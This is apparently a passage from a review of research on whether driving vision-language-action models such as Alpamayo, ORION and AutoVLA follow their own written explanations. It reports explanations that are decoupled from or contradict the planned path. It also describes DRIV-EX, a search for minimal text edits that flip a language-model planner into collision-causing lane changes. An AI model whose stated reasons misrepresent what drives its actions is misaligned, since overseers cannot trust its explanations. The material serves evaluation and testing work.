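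Chembu and colleagues looked for signs of the damage inside the networks by measuring effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity varies from one input to another. On the three lower levels of question, it averaged between 43 and 58 in the last ten layers of Cosmos-Reason-2 but only between 1.4 and 3.7 in those of Alpamayo-1.5, where activity was therefore almost the same for very different questions. OpenREAD's last layers showed no such collapse. On counterfactual questions, Alpamayo's effective rank recovered and its deficit shrank to 18.3 points, although Alpamayo's last layers still did little to change the predicted next word. The collapse is consistent with the low scores, but these measurements do not show which stage of training caused it.

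### Did rewarding agreement do the damage?

The proposed cause is a reward for agreement between text and plan. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a final training stage that uses reinforcement learning with a three-part reward. For the first part, a large reasoning model grades the reasoning trace from 0 to 5 against a reference trace. For the second, a program converts the planned path into meta-actions and gives 1 if they match the behaviour in the text and 0 if they don't. It also gives 0 if it can't match the text to one of its listed driving decisions. The third part scores the path on collisions, jerkiness and how close it is to the human's path.

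Chembu and colleagues suggest that this ties the model's language to ordinary driving. Reasoning that doesn't correspond to a typical manoeuvre loses reward, even if it would correctly answer an unusual causal question. OpenREAD, whose reward has a separate part for answering driving questions correctly regardless of the planned path, lost only 2.3 points. RecogDrive, whose reinforcement learning changed only its path planner and not its language model, lost 8.7 points.

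The order of the three losses fits the hypothesis, but the models also differ in their base models, their data and their earlier training on recorded examples. Any of these differences could explain the order, and nobody retrained one model with another's reward. Chembu and colleagues acknowledge that they are interpreting the results and did not test the hypothesis experimentally. Elsewhere, they attribute the whole gap between OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA to reward design, which is hard to reconcile with UniDrive-VLA's absence from their own list of reward-trained models.

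Alpamayo's earlier training is a plausible rival explanation. Before the reinforcement stage, developers trained it to imitate short reasoning traces built around a closed list of driving decisions. A model trained this way for long enough may lose its ability to answer other questions. The reinforcement stage is also a less likely cause of such a large loss because it penalises large departures from the starting model.

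Foutter and colleagues provide the closest outside evidence on the reinforcement stage. They compared Alpamayo models from before and after this stage on 200 driving samples, and a human annotator judged whether the reasoning fitted the scene. The paths often became more accurate even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so this kind of training can improve a plan without improving the explanation. The study did not include causal questions, however, and does not show whether agreement was the harmful part of the reward. Testing the same two versions on the CausalDriveBench questions would show directly how much of the 33.7 points was lost before the reinforcement stage.

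It is also unclear how strongly Alpamayo's text and path are connected. When Chembu and colleagues swapped the model's rationale in a single scene, its path did not change. But Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the same model more broadly and found that its reasoning had a strong causal effect on its path.

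## Changing the explanation to see whether the plan follows

Chembu and colleagues used the same basic method as Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *VLADriveBench*, but the two teams reached conflicting verdicts on Alpamayo-1.5. Both kept the scene fixed, replaced the text the model had written about it, and had the model plan again from the replacement. If both runs also use the same random numbers, any difference between the two planned paths must come from the change of text.

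### Swapping the text and subtracting a paraphrase

At the crossing, the model writes that it will slow down because a pedestrian is entering. The researchers replace this with "the crossing is clear, keep speed" and leave the images and ego history unchanged. For the Alpamayo models, they run the language model over the new sentence to recompute the stored results that the path generator reads. ORION answers three questions before it plans (what the scene looks like, which objects matter and what the car should do), so the researchers replace those answers.

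Because new wording alone can move the path, Manalu and colleagues subtract the effect of a paraphrase. For a scene $s$ and an edit $T$,

$$d_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big), \qquad \Delta_T(s) = d_T(s) - d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s).$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path the model plans from its own text, $a_T$ is the path after the edit, and $D$ is the displacement error between them. If changing the text to "the crossing is clear" moves the path by 1.2 metres on average, and changing it to "someone is crossing, so reduce speed" moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the meaning is the difference, 0.9 metres.

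The subtraction can understate the effect of meaning, because distances in different directions can't simply be added. Suppose new wording shifts a point on the path 0.3 metres sideways and new meaning shifts it 0.4 metres backwards. The point moves 0.5 metres in total, so subtracting the 0.3 metres due to wording leaves 0.2, half the true effect of meaning. Like any displacement error, the measure also doesn't show whether the car braked or sped up.

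The studies use several other edits as controls. The table applies them to the crossing.

| Edit | What replaces the model's sentence | What a large shift in the path would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Re-insertion | The same sentence, put back by the editing procedure | The procedure itself disturbs the path |
| Deletion | Nothing | The path depends on there being some text |
| Filler | A string of full stops of the same length | The path depends on there being real words |
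| Negation | A fixed template: the way is clear, so there is no need to stop | The path depends on the stated decision |
| Rewrite | Another language model's version with a different decision | The same, with more natural wording |
| Swap | A decision sentence from a different scene | The same, with text the model really wrote |

Re-inserting the original explanation should leave the path unchanged. This is evidence that the procedure works only if some edit to the explanation does change the path, because the path would also stay the same if the text never reached the path generator.

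The results of deleting the explanation are easy to misread. A model may plan well from the images when the text is missing, yet follow a false sentence when given one. A model that has always been given text may also plan badly without it, even if it never used the text's meaning.

### DriveMind: what retraining can't settle

Song and colleagues raised the question in October 2025 with DriveMind, a set of nuPlan driving samples with written reasoning. Besides the version that did as well without images, they trained one that received images but produced no reasoning. It scored 92.58 on the open-loop measure at three seconds, and the version that reasoned first scored 92.56.

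Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate paths did not make the reasoning more useful. The reasoning version's score fell to 92.25. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, it scored 77.84 with the ego history, current motion and navigation text, but only 27.84 without them. The original model had scored 31.50 before any driving training.

They also altered these text inputs in trained models. In one test, they added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's forward speed. This moved the end of the planned path by 5.9 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. In another, they mirrored the car's past path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and the planned manoeuvre reversed too. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote a correct argument, based on the scene,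 for going in one direction while planning a path in the other.

Song and colleagues conclude that planning relies on these text inputs as a shortcut and that the reasoning is a by-product, which they call the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. They also measured attention, the weight a network gives to each earlier token. In the last layer, while the model was writing the path, 27% of its attention went to the ego history and other text inputs, 19% to its own reasoning and under 2% to the images.

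Manalu and colleagues object that the training comparisons don't show what any one finished model does with its own text. They are right, for the same reason that a good score without images doesn't show that a model with images ignores them. The mirrored history is better evidence because it shows that the ego history can override the text, but the text might still have had some influence. Attention is weaker evidence because a network can attend to a token without the token changing the output, and 19% is not negligible.

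A revised version of the DriveMind study directly tests whether a model's plans follow its stated decisions. Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision in a finished model's trace with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model continue and plan. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. Both scores should have dropped sharply if the plans had followed the new decisions, so the decision in the model's trace evidently had little effect on its plans.

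The test is limited because it left the rest of the trace in place, including a scene description and an analysis that supported the original plan. Song and colleagues report only scores, not how far the paths moved, and they did not compare the swap with a paraphrase. The model also barely used its camera images. Replacing them with images of a contradictory scene left the open-loop score at 92.36. The results may therefore not apply to planners that rely more on their cameras.

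### Four models with edited text

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues tested four finished models with the whole set of edits. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, which draws on nuScenes, and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's public recordings. One language model wrote the paraphrases and rewrites, and another classified the decision in each trace by speed and direction. They ran each test with three sets of random numbers.

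For scale, they also blanked each model's cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table shows the average effect of each edit, minus the effect of the paraphrase, as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model and recordings | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
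| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA's and ORION's plans more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, changing the decision in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both sets of recordings, so the choice of scenes probably isn't the cause.

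Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its explanation moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but all three changes of meaning had a clear effect. A deletion test alone would have suggested that the explanation was irrelevant. Alpamayo-R1 fell in between. Rewriting its explanation had a strong effect on the path, but swapping or negating it had little.

The comparison between models is slightly uneven because the changes of meaning covered different parts of the text. They covered the whole one-sentence trace for the Alpamayo models, only the part that explains the action for AutoVLA, and only the justification after the recommended action for ORION. ORION's edited text could therefore have contained "slow down" followed by a reason not to. Contradictory text should have less effect than a trace that is wrong throughout, so some of Alpamayo-1.5's apparent sensitivity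 to meaning may come from the more thorough edit.

AutoVLA may also have had little opportunity to learn to use its written reasoning. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) found in *ReactBench-AD* that it wrote the same generic reasoning for every sample in their tests. Its reasoning was more varied in the study by Manalu and colleagues, but when a model's reasoning is often boilerplate, planning from it has little benefit.

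Changing the explanation shifted Alpamayo-1.5's path by at most an average of 0.64 metres over its whole length and 2.1 metres at its end. A steady change in acceleration of only about 0.09 m/s² would move a 6.4-second path, the length Alpamayo plans, by about this much. The human driver at the crossing braked at 2 m/s². Even blanking the cameras moved the path by only 3.28 metres on average, equivalent to about 0.5 m/s², presumably because the model could still plan from the ego history. The shift from changing the explanation was 19% of that, a modest share of an effect that was itself fairly modest. These are averages over many scenes, though, so a large response in some could be hidden among small ones in the rest.

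### Left, right and the shape of the road

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited text with their paths. For every scene in which the text committed the car to the left or right, they checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM and 66 of 74 from NVIDIA's recordings. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance.

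They conclude that the Alpamayo models' stated direction gives almost no information about where the car will go. The path's endpoint is a good test of this for a turn at a junction, but most of the Alpamayo examples they print are nudges, such as moving slightly right to pass a truck that blocks the left of the lane. A nudge might be half a metre, and the car may well be back in the middle of its lane before the path ends.

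On a bend, the shape of the road easily hides a movement this small. A car at 10 m/s covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. If the road curves left with a radius of 200 metres, the car ends about 10 metres to the left of its initial heading, whether or not it nudged right. Even a gentle bend with a radius of two kilometres shifts the endpoint by about a metre. If nudges to the right are as common on left-hand bends as on right-hand ones, a model that always did what it wrote could still appear to match only about half the time.

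The endpoint is therefore not a fair measure of a nudge, and the score of 71 out of 155 is weak evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 ignores its stated direction. It doesn't show that the model follows it either. Measuring from the centre of the lane would be better, but according to Theodoridis and colleagues, NVIDIA's recordings lack the map data for such checks. It would be simpler to compare the paths the model produces for "nudge left" and "nudge right" in the same scene. The road is the same for both, so its curve cancels out. Some of the rewrites by Manalu and colleagues reverse the direction this way, so they may already have the data.

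AutoVLA's high score is hard to interpret for a different reason. The typical endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM were 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were real turns. But AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left without either affecting the other. The text edits fit this reading, since AutoVLA's path seldom followed a change in the text's meaning.

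### ORION and the word "depicts"

In June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues at Uber found an even larger gap between agreement and influence. They tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator, using scenes with one important feature each, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a traffic light. Three language models labelled each trace as a decision to speed up, keep speed or slow down. The researchers compared these labels with the planner's target speed, counting ambiguous cases as agreement. They averaged the results over each metre of road so that a long wait at a red light would not dominate.

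ORION's text and actions agreed in 74–100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement was near-perfect for a pedestrian standing in the lane, but only 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the Alpamayo models brake early and then creep forward, while their text still calls for slowing down.

Part of the gap could also come from the measurement. At speeds of 2 to 4 m/s, the action planned by the Alpamayo models was classed as "keep speed" in all but one of more than 4,500 cases, whatever the text. That label covers any requested change below 10% at these speeds. If the request is for a tenth of a second ahead, as the simulator's update rate suggests, the car would have to brake at around 3 m/s² to be classed as slowing down. ORION used a different controller, so its requests may have registered more easily.

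Agreement did not reliably indicate the quality of the text. When a pedestrian stood in the lane, ORION's text referred to things that weren't there in 50–72% of cases, compared with 17–21% for the Alpamayo models. About one in seven of ORION's traces contradicted itself.

The researchers then replaced ORION's text in a scene where the city street was empty and the light was green. One replacement was a trace ORION had written just before it braked. The table shows how each replacement changed the distance the car planned to cover in three seconds.

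| Text given to ORION | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| Its own text, re-inserted | 0.00 m |
| The trace from when it braked | −0.43 m |
| The same trace with its words shuffled | −0.42 m |
| "Depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| "Depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m |
| "Depicts", three times in each answer | +0.23 m |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 m |
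| The light is red, so stop | +0.22 m |

Shuffling the words into nonsense did not remove the effect, and text made of one repeated word slowed the car more than real text did. Even the trace from when ORION braked contained no instruction to brake. It described a clear road with one car 30 metres ahead and recommended staying in the lane.

Text describing real reasons to stop made the car plan to drive farther. When ORION drove in a simulator with the pedestrian text inserted at every step, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 m/s. Its training data came from the same simulator, so unfamiliar images can't explain the increase.

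ORION's path depends on its text in some way, but not on what the text means. Its text and actions probably agree because both respond to the same images. Manalu and colleagues found a similar result with real images, where filler affected ORION's path more than any change of meaning did.

### An invented car on an empty road

Nguyen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Alpamayo-1.5. On the empty street, they replaced its sentence with an instruction to stop for a stationary car blocking the lane, although no car was there. Averaged over single plans, the distance covered in two seconds fell by 0.39 metres. An invented pedestrian reduced it by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear increased it by 0.08 metres. Re-inserting the model's own sentence changed nothing. Unlike ORION, the model responded in the direction each sentence called for.

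When the car drove itself and received the false sentence at every step, it travelled 20.1 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds (95% interval: 17.1 to 23.0 metres). With the invented pedestrian, it travelled 14.9 metres less. The instruction to accelerate made no measurable difference in this test.

On a second route, a quiet suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, got stuck, and failed to finish in any of four attempts. When its text was replaced with the instruction to accelerate, it finished all four. Its false explanations had apparently kept it from finishing, and Nguyen and colleagues see this risk in any planner that follows its text.

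The pedestrian sentence shortened Alpamayo-R1's plans by only 0.04 metres, about an eighth of its effect on Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning used to align Alpamayo-1.5's text with its actions. Manalu and colleagues, who also found Alpamayo-1.5 more sensitive to most changes of meaning, describe this training as the only difference between the two models. But Nguyen and colleagues also list a stronger language model and more training data, so the cause is uncertain.

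### Why the verdicts on Alpamayo-1.5 differ

Chembu and colleagues used one nuScenes scene, in which the car is accelerating straight through a green light. They gave Alpamayo-1.5 five rationales: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. The planned paths nearly overlapped, even when the researchers hid the images, the ego history, or both. OpenREAD's path also did not follow the rationales when the model had the images, but it began to follow them once the images were hidden. The researchers conclude that the reasoning is decorative.

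This is the weakest evidence of the three studies. One scene can't support a general claim, and the researchers judged the paths by eye. It is also odd that the path did not respond to the new rationale with everything hidden, when the rationale was almost the only information left, since the same model responded to its text in two larger studies. The new text may never have reached the path generator. Testing a scene in which the text was known to matter could have checked this.

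One of their results does match the larger studies. When they hid the rationale but kept the images and ego history, Alpamayo-1.5's path hardly changed, much as in the deletion test by Manalu and colleagues. The model can plan without the rationale, but a false rationale can still change the plan.

The two larger studies differ mostly in how they judge the size of the effect. Nguyen and colleagues call the text strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak. Yet losing 0.39 metres in two seconds takes only about 0.2 m/s² of extra braking, not far above the 0.09 m/s² that would account for the largest shift on real recordings. Nguyen and colleagues call the effect large partly because it was consistent. It was about as big as the typical variation between cases, which is statistically large even when the distance is short.

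The 20.1 metres probably comes from many small effects adding up. It corresponds to steady extra braking of about 1.2 m/s², several times the effect on a single plan. Each plan slowed the car a little, the lower speed entered the ego history, and the next plan started from there with the same false sentence. In ordinary driving, the model would write a new sentence each time, so a single mistake would matter less, but a persistent one, like the imaginary speed bumps, could still stop the car.

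Nguyen and colleagues expect simulated images to weaken Alpamayo-1.5's vision and exaggerate the influence of its text, because the model was trained mainly on real recordings. They therefore treat their distances as upper limits. Even in the simulator, the text lost its influence when a car actually occupied the lane.

In a November 2026 study, Theodoridis and colleagues used images closer to what Alpamayo-1.5 was trained on. They inserted pedestrians and cars into NVIDIA's recordings, then swapped the traces that the model wrote for the original and edited versions of each scene. Adding an obstacle to the images made the plan safer by much more than supplying a trace that mentioned an obstacle the images didn't show. When the obstacle was visible, the trace that mentioned it led to safer plans than the trace that did not. But even with an explicit instruction to stop immediately, the car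 collided in most cases.

Unfamiliar images can't explain everything, because nuScenes is probably unfamiliar to Alpamayo-1.5 too. If unfamiliar images always increased the influence of the text, Chembu and colleagues should have seen some effect.

The studies also measured different kinds of motion. Nguyen and colleagues measured only how far forward the car planned to go, while Manalu and colleagues' test of stated directions measured only its final sideways position. The text may well influence speed more than steering, because the road largely determines where a car can steer but usually allows a range of speeds. Nobody has directly compared the text's effects on speed and steering.

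The evidence suggests that Alpamayo-1.5's text has a real but limited effect on its driving. The text slightly changes the model's speed in the direction it calls for, most clearly when the images don't settle how fast to drive, but the images usually have more influence. This falls well short of the strict standard of faithfulness proposed by Foutter and colleagues, which doesn't let the images override the text.

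It is also unclear which part of the sentence affects the plan. The invented pedestrian and the invented car both came with an instruction to stop, and the other edits to Alpamayo's text changed the stated decision too, usually together with the reason. None of these studies kept "stop" and changed only the reason. They show that the decision in the text can affect the plan, but the reason, such as "because a pedestrian is entering the crossing", might have no effect.

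## Changing the scene to see whether plan and explanation follow

Researchers can also test a stated reason by changing the scene. If a model's output gives a pedestrian as the reason for slowing, they can remove the pedestrian from the camera images, run the model again, and compare the new explanation and path with the originals. If the new explanation no longer mentions the pedestrian but the car still slows, the original explanation looks doubtful, though this can also happen when the pedestrian did affect the original plan.

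### Removing the object that the model named

Manalu and colleagues ran this check on AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models, alongside their text edits. They used NVIDIA's recordings because few DriveLM scenes contain a single removable object that would appear in a model's explanation as the reason for its plan.

The researchers first extracted the object from the model's explanation, such as "the stopped truck", and dropped cases where the reason given was not a single physical object. A detector located the object in the first frame that showed it, a second network traced its outline, and a third followed the outline through the remaining frames. The researchers repeated this for every camera that showed the object and corrected the outlines by hand. An image generator then filled the outlined area with plausible background.

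To choose the generator, five annotators rated sample frames from three candidates on a five-point scale. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, and the other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. ObjectClear also removes shadows, reflections and glare, which could otherwise reveal that an object had been there. A final check excluded scenes with visible damage or leftover clues, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights.

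The study lists 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, but it is unclear whether these were counted before or after the final check. The sets differ because each model names its own objects, so a difference between two models could reflect different scenes.

Across these cases, the new explanations no longer described the removed object as present. That is encouraging, since Alpamayo-1.5 wrote about imaginary speed bumps in a simulator. But the test is fairly easy, because any model that describes what its cameras show would pass.

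The new path did not always match the newly stated manoeuvre. In the example Manalu and colleagues give, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation is first that it will move right because a stopped truck blocks the left of its lane. When the truck is removed, the explanation becomes that it will move left because a vehicle is entering from the right, yet the path stays about the same. The same path can't move both right and left, so at least one explanation must be wrong about it, unless the sideways shift is too small to see.

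The researchers judged the paths by eye and don't report how often this happens. They also define a measure of how far each removal moved the path, relative to blanking the cameras, but publish no results for it. Mismatches clearly exist, but there is little evidence here of whether the named objects had influenced the plans.

Even a measured distance would need a control, like the paraphrase in the text edits, because editing alone may change the path. For images, the control would be to remove something irrelevant, such as a parked van of about the same size, which Manalu and colleagues did not do.

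### Hiding the cause of an accident

Oh and Lee included such a control in their masking test on accident videos, which compared each decision with the one made for the unmasked video. People changed their decisions mainly when the mask hid the cause.

The models showed little of this selectivity. After counterfactual training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 52.4% of cases when the mask covered the cause, 54.6% when it covered an irrelevant object and 51.9% when it covered background. All three rates were higher than the roughly 46% without that training, so the training made the model change its decision more often without making it more sensitive to the cause in particular.

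The clearest exception among the 16 versions is InternVL2-2B, also the only model that got better at recognising accidents. After counterfactual training, its rates were 45.1% for the cause, 40.4% for irrelevant objects and 41.6% for background. But the gaps were nearly as large without the training (40.8%, 36.7% and 38.5%), so the training probably didn't create them. Oh and Lee don't give the number of clips in this test. If there were only a few hundred, gaps of this size could be due to chance.

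Change rates near one half are suspicious because an unstable model would produce them whatever the mask covered. If a model picks one decision 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time, two runs on the same unmasked clip would disagree 46.5% of the time. Oh and Lee report no baseline from repeated runs and do not specify whether the models sampled their answers at random in this test.

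Their other results suggest that the baseline could be high. On clips that needed a stop, the counterfactual version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose "stop" only 45.7% of the time, yet nearly always chose it at least once in 16 attempts, so its decisions about the same clip varied a lot. If every clip had the same 45.7% chance of a "stop", two runs without a mask would disagree about stopping about half the time. The real figure is probably lower, since some clips are easier than others.

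If the models instead always gave their most likely answer in the masking test, the masks, not randomness, must have changed roughly half the decisions. That would suggest the models were reacting to damage to the images. A masked-out patch is unlike anything in ordinary driving video, and *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* reports that minor changes to the input can alter such models' answers or push them towards near-random guessing. Oh and Lee do not say what their masks looked like or whether the three kinds covered similar areas.

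Neither problem fully undermines their conclusion. A very large effect from hiding the cause should still stand out from the other two conditions, but a moderate one could easily be missed. Suppose a model answers "stop" in 60% of runs and "keep" in 40%, and hiding the cause changes this to 40% "stop" and 60% "keep". The model stops a third less often, but its change rate is 52%, compared with 48% for a mask that has no effect.

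Reporting how often the model stopped under each mask would be more informative. Hiding the cause of an accident should lead to less braking, but the change rate counts a switch to braking the same as a switch away from it.

### Which parts of the image the words depend on

Oh and Lee also used token activation maps, which estimate how much each word a model writes depends on each part of the image. They compared the highlighted area with a box drawn around the cause of the accident. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 100%.

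The table shows the scores for individual words before reinforcement fine-tuning, without and with counterfactual training.

| Question to the model | InternVL2.5-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most critical object? | 9.6% → 9.5% | 16.4% → 16.0% |
| What should the car do now? | 7.8% → 8.6% | 17.4% → 17.5% |
| A counterfactual question about the cause | 7.9% → 8.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

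Oh and Lee conclude that counterfactual training does not change how the models use visual evidence. This is nearly right, since the score for the last two questions never rose by more than 2.3 points, though it did rise in all ten comparisons, including those with the reinforcement-trained versions.

A model could depend heavily on the pedestrian and still score no higher than these two did. For example, if the highlighted area covers the whole pedestrian plus an area of surrounding street five times as large, the score is about 17%.

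### Searching for the smallest change that flips a plan

In both studies, the researchers chose what to remove. The alternative is to search for any small change that would flip the plan. A typical question of this kind, from the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), is how the scene would have to differ for the car to keep driving instead of stopping. In *OCTET*, Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched for small, interpretable changes to street images that would flip a vision model's decision.

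*DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to LC-LLM, a language model that plans from text alone. LC-LLM reads a description of a motorway scene, including the car's type, size, speed and past positions, and the type, speed and distance of the vehicles around it. It then writes a few notable features, a lane decision (keep, left or right) and the car's positions for the next four seconds. It has no camera input, so it is not a VLA, but text is much easier to edit cleanly than an image.

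For an original description $x^o$ and a target decision $y^*$, the search problem is

$$\min_x \; c(x^o, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^* = \arg\max_z P(z \mid x).$$

The value of $c$ is low when the new description $x$ is fluent and close to the original. The condition requires $y^*$ to be the planner's most likely decision. Trying every combination is impractical because an average scene has 270 billion of them, even with only three possible values for each changeable token. DRIV-EX instead repeats three steps.

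1. It represents each token as a list of numbers, finds the real token closest to each list, and runs the planner on the resulting text.
2. It calculates which shifts in the numbers would make the target decision more likely, and applies them.
3. A second language model, trained on scene descriptions, rewrites the text. At each position $i$ it picks the token $v$ with the highest value of $l_{i,v} + B_{i,v} + B'_{i,v}$. Here $l$ is higher for tokens that read naturally at that point, $B$ for tokens close to the shifted numbers, and $B'$ for tokens close to the original text.

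After 15 rounds, the method returns the version that flipped the decision while staying closest to the original. The rewriting step keeps the text readable. PEZ, an older method without this step, flipped 97.3% of decisions in one set of scenes, but more than half of its texts were no longer valid scene descriptions.

Cardiel and colleagues built the planner from three different language models and tried to flip safe decisions into dangerous ones. Each target was the manoeuvre the recorded driver had made, nearly always a lane change, in a scene where it would lead to a collision within four seconds if speeds stayed constant. Real drivers adjust their speed, so many of these collisions would presumably not happen on the road.

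A case in the table is a success if the decision flips and the description is valid and very close to the original. During refinement, the method restores changed values to the originals wherever it can and keeps the best version.

| Language model | Scenes | Decision flipped | Success | Success with collision | Success after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 75 | 64.0% | 61.3% | 56.0% | 65.3% |
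| Mistral-7B | 49 | 83.7% | 69.4% | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90 | 58.9% | 34.4% | 22.2% | 55.6% |

The best rival method on Llama3 succeeded in 58.7% of scenes, two scenes fewer than DRIV-EX, but used about five times as much computation. Cardiel and colleagues also tuned the methods on the same 75 scenes. DRIV-EX had a larger lead on Mistral, at 69.4% to 57.1%. On Qwen2.5, the big gain from refinement shows that many of the original changes were unnecessary or harmful. A small change that flips a plan may exist even when the search doesn't find one, so a failed search doesn't show that the plan is robust.

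The search targets only the lane decision, but the planned path also matched the flipped decision in all counterfactuals for Llama3, 91.8% for Mistral and 90.0% for Qwen2.5. This close agreement is unsurprising because this planner generates its decision and path in one stream of text.

### Shortcuts that the search exposed

To test whether the search finds real causes, Cardiel and colleagues trained two planners on data with deliberate shortcuts. In one training set, the car was always described as a "truck" when it moved right and a "car" when it moved left. In the other, the last digit of the surrounding vehicles' speeds revealed the decision. Both planners did very well on data with the same pattern as their training set. On ordinary data, their lane-decision scores fell to 0.59 and 0.43 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.91 for a planner with normal training.

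The search easily found the planted vehicle shortcut. It changed the vehicle type in 89.5% of cases, compared with 8.0% for other parts of the description, though there were only 19 cases. It changed the telltale digits 52.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% for other parts. This is unusually good evidence for an explanation method because the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

They then searched for unknown shortcuts in the normally trained planners. For Llama3, the most important input was the car's own sideways speed. Raising it from almost zero to between 0.47 and 4 km/h towards the right often changed the plan from "keep lane" to a right lane change that ended in a collision. A forward speed above 97 km/h made a move to the left more likely, probably because drivers in the training data moved left to overtake. Mistral and Qwen2.5 depended more on the surrounding vehicles.

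Cardiel and colleagues call the sideways speed a shortcut. A car already drifting right is usually changing lane, so the cue is good for predicting what a human driver is about to do, but it is a poor reason for a planner to change lane when the next lane is occupied. The problem closely resembles the ego history shortcut.

Retraining without sideways speed and acceleration reduced predicted collisions on the full validation set only from 753 to 736, about 3.1% of cases in both versions. One likely reason is that the description still lists the car's past positions, from which a planner can work out its sideways movement. Removing all speeds and accelerations reduced collisions to 631 but doubled the forward error of the planned paths.

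### Found and stated counterfactuals

A counterfactual that DRIV-EX finds is true of the planner, because the planner has run on the changed description and its decision flipped. A model can also state a counterfactual about itself, such as "I would have kept my speed if the crossing had been empty", but that is only a prediction until somebody tests it on the changed scene. Stating one takes far less compute than running DRIV-EX and doesn't require access to the model's internals, which DRIV-EX needs.

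In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked language models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. They assessed whether each edit was valid (it changed the prediction) and minimal (it changed no more than necessary). The edits were typically valid, but Mayne and colleagues still conclude that these explanations are unreliable. Cardiel and colleagues cite this study and one by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) as showing that prompting does not produce valid counterfactuals. That doesn't quite match what Mayne and colleagues found about validity.

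Validity is a weak standard because a large enough change will flip almost any plan. "The car would have kept its speed if the crossing had been empty, the light green and the road clear" is true of most planners and doesn't show which of the three conditions mattered. Counterfactuals found by search can have changes too small to be useful explanations. Changing the last digit of another car's speed may flip a plan, but nobody would accept that as a reason for changing lane. A search also returns one change when many others may flip the plan too.

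A good measure of counterfactual consistency would be how often the features a planner lists are the ones whose change flips its decision. LC-LLM seems well suited to this test. In a training example that Cardiel and colleagues print, the text lists sideways speed as a notable feature just before the decision to move right. Cardiel and colleagues did not report how often the listed features matched those that flipped the decision.

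### How a scene edit can mislead

The easiest result to interpret is one where removing an object changes the plan by clearly more than the control edits do. This shows that the object influenced the plan, though not necessarily through the explanation.

Editing artefacts can make an irrelevant object seem important. A faint smear where a parked van was erased might change the planned path even if the van itself had no effect. The high ratings for ObjectClear only partly rule this out, because the annotators judged individual frames. ObjectClear fills in each frame separately, so the background might flicker between frames. Erasing an empty patch of road of the same size would show how much the editing alone changes the path.

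An important object can also seem irrelevant. If traffic is queuing just beyond the crossing, removing only the pedestrian may not change the plan, because the queue is enough to slow the car. Removing only the queue may not change it either. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) requires the concepts in an explanation to have been necessary for the model's answer. "Slowing for the pedestrian" fails this standard here, even if the planner did respond to the pedestrian. Removing both objects would show that at least one of them mattered.

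Manalu and colleagues left the ego history unchanged, and a falling speed in that history can act as a second sufficient cause in the same way. The table shows how three simple planners would behave at the crossing.

| Input | Uses only the pedestrian | Uses only the ego history | Uses either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, falling speed | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| No pedestrian, falling speed | Keeps speed | Slows | Slows |
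| Pedestrian, steady speed | Slows | Keeps speed | Slows |
| No pedestrian, steady speed | Keeps speed | Keeps speed | Keeps speed |

Removing the pedestrian from a recording of a braking car compares only the top two rows. In those rows, the planner that uses either cue behaves the same as the one that uses only the ego history. At a steady speed, however, the planner that uses either cue would brake for the pedestrian, while the one that uses only the ego history would drive on.

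DRIV-EX's edits have a related flaw. The car's past positions do not appear among the items it can change, so an edited description may combine a clear sideways speed with a history of driving straight ahead. In the printed training example, by contrast, the car had a sideways speed of 3.49 km/h and had moved 1.54 metres sideways over the previous two seconds. A planner's response to a contradictory description may reveal little about how it handles a real lane change.

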